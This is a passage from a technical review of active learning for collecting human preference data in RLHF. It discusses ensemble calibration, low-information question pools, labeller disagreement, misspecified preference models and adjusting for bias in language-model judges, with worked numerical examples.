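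Yet the same models were well calibrated. Answers they gave a probability of 70% came up about 70% of the time. The two findings are compatible. Suppose every model in an ensemble predicts 70% for each of 100 pairs, but the true probability is 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the rest. The predictions are perfectly calibrated on average but wrong for every pair, and the models all agree. We therefore can't tell from calibration whether a learner can pick out the questions it needs to ask.

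Gleave and Irving blame the models' shared starting point. Each model in their ensemble began as a copy of one pretrained language model with a new final layer, and the copies remained similar after fine-tuning. They suspect an unavoidable trade-off between needing few answers and having models that differ, because fine-tuning needs few answers precisely when the model stays close to where it started.

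Melikidze and colleagues dealt with this by pulling each small network in their ensemble towards its own random starting point, most strongly early in training. An additional penalty keeps each network's scores centred on zero, so that a constant difference between networks' scores does not look like disagreement.

For uncertainty sampling, Gleave and Irving suggest a different cause. In their data, the respondent's uncertainty varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the model's uncertainty.

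### Pools with little to choose between

Selection can help only to the extent that questions differ in how much information they provide. If the pairs in a pool provide between 0.10 and 0.12 bits each, evenly spread, a perfect selection rule yields at most 9% more information per question than random selection. If one pair in ten provides 0.5 bits and the rest provide 0.01, a perfect rule yields over eight times as much information per question as random selection until the 0.5-bit pairs run out.

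Oh and colleagues think that their pools were of the first kind. All the replies came from the language model in training, so almost any pair was relevant to what it would write next. The replies from Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models differed far more in quality, and the choice of rule made a large difference to fine-tuning. Gleave and Irving, discussing their own negative result, say that a learner that could write new pairs might find better questions than any in a fixed pool.

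Information gain can choose poorly from a varied pool. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rule ignores which inputs the model will later face, so it tends to favour data of little relevance. For example, a garbled prompt in an obscure format may reveal a lot about parameters that affect only garbled prompts. The paper's method instead scores a question by how much its answer would reveal about predictions on typical inputs. This gave better predictions than ordinary information gain across a range of data sets and models. Melo and colleagues' bonus for unusual prompts could make the problem worse, and they warn that it may reward nonsense.

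### Respondents who disagree

Melo and colleagues report that two people who label the same pair of replies typically agree only 60–75% of the time. If each labeller independently picks the more popular reply with the same probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so r is between 72% and 85%. A single answer then provides at most 0.15 bits about which reply is more popular if r is 72%, and at most 0.40 bits if r is 85%. According to Mussmann and Liang's formula, the long-run saving from uncertainty sampling at these error rates is at most a factor of about 3.4, and there may be no saving at all.

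A learner that treats this disagreement as random noise also misses its causes, such as the differences in taste that Zhou and Biyik suspected among their annotators. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends D-optimal design so that the learner chooses both the conversation and the respondent. This helps when some respondents are more reliable than others, but the learner still has to decide whose preferences to learn.

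### A wrong model and an unusual sample

Randomly selected pairs resemble the pool they are drawn from, an advantage that none of the scores measure. When the learner's model of preferences is wrong, pairs selected by a score can introduce errors that more answers do not correct.

Suppose that respondents' utility rises by 1 for each additional hundred words up to 300 words, then stays level. The learner wrongly assumes that utility rises at a constant rate, and the pool has replies of 100 to 900 words. A D-optimal learner with no initial view on length asks about the most extreme pair, 100 words against 900. The true utility gap is 2, so respondents pick the longer reply 88% of the time, and the learner concludes that each hundred words adds 0.25 to utility. It then predicts that 62% of respondents would prefer 300 words to 100, when the true figure is 88%. It also predicts that 82% would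 prefer 900 words to 300, when respondents are indifferent.

The learner asks about the extreme pair again because, under its new estimate, that pair still scores 6.7, compared with 0.9 for the pair of 100 and 300 words. The answers are as reliable as its model predicted, so its confidence grows. A learner that drew random pairs from the lengths its language model usually writes would have the same wrong model, but would fit it to the lengths that matter.

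In 2021, Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth analysed the statistical bias that comes from choosing training data by active learning. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* examines the same problem in experiments chosen by information gain.

Du and colleagues show that selection can also expose a bias in the respondent. Suppose a language model judge overstates people's preference for detailed replies by 10 percentage points on technical prompts and understates it by 10 points on casual ones. If the pool holds equal numbers of both, the errors cancel out, and a check of the judge's average error on the whole pool would not reveal them. But a learner that rates technical prompts as more informative and takes 80% of its questions from them will overstate the preference by 6 points on average.

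Their nuisance-adjusted design estimates the judge's bias together with people's preferences, and counts only the information about preferences that is left after doing so. With one unknown of each kind, the remaining information is

A − C² / D

where A is the apparent information about preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two have the same effect on the answers. One set of questions might have A = 10, C = 8 and D = 10, which leaves 3.6. Another with A = 6, C = 2 and D = 10 looks less informative but leaves 5.6. The design also gives more weight to errors in reward that would change the language model's behaviour. This is the principle behind expected identification value, with the index restricted to what the developer can use.

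A good part of the improvement comes from the adjustment. A design with the same weighting but no adjustment had a regret of 0.00281, and adding the adjustment reduced it by 29%, to 0.00199. The adjusted design beat ordinary D-optimal design by 19% on average and did better in 12 of the 15 splits of the data.

But the learner needs information about the form of the judge's bias, and in Du and colleagues' experiments it learned this from earlier comparisons that both people and judges had answered. In a simulation with 960 new answers from each source, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when those earlier data were scarce. The two designs did equally well when there were about as many earlier comparisons as new answers from the judge, and the adjusted design did better once there were twice as many.
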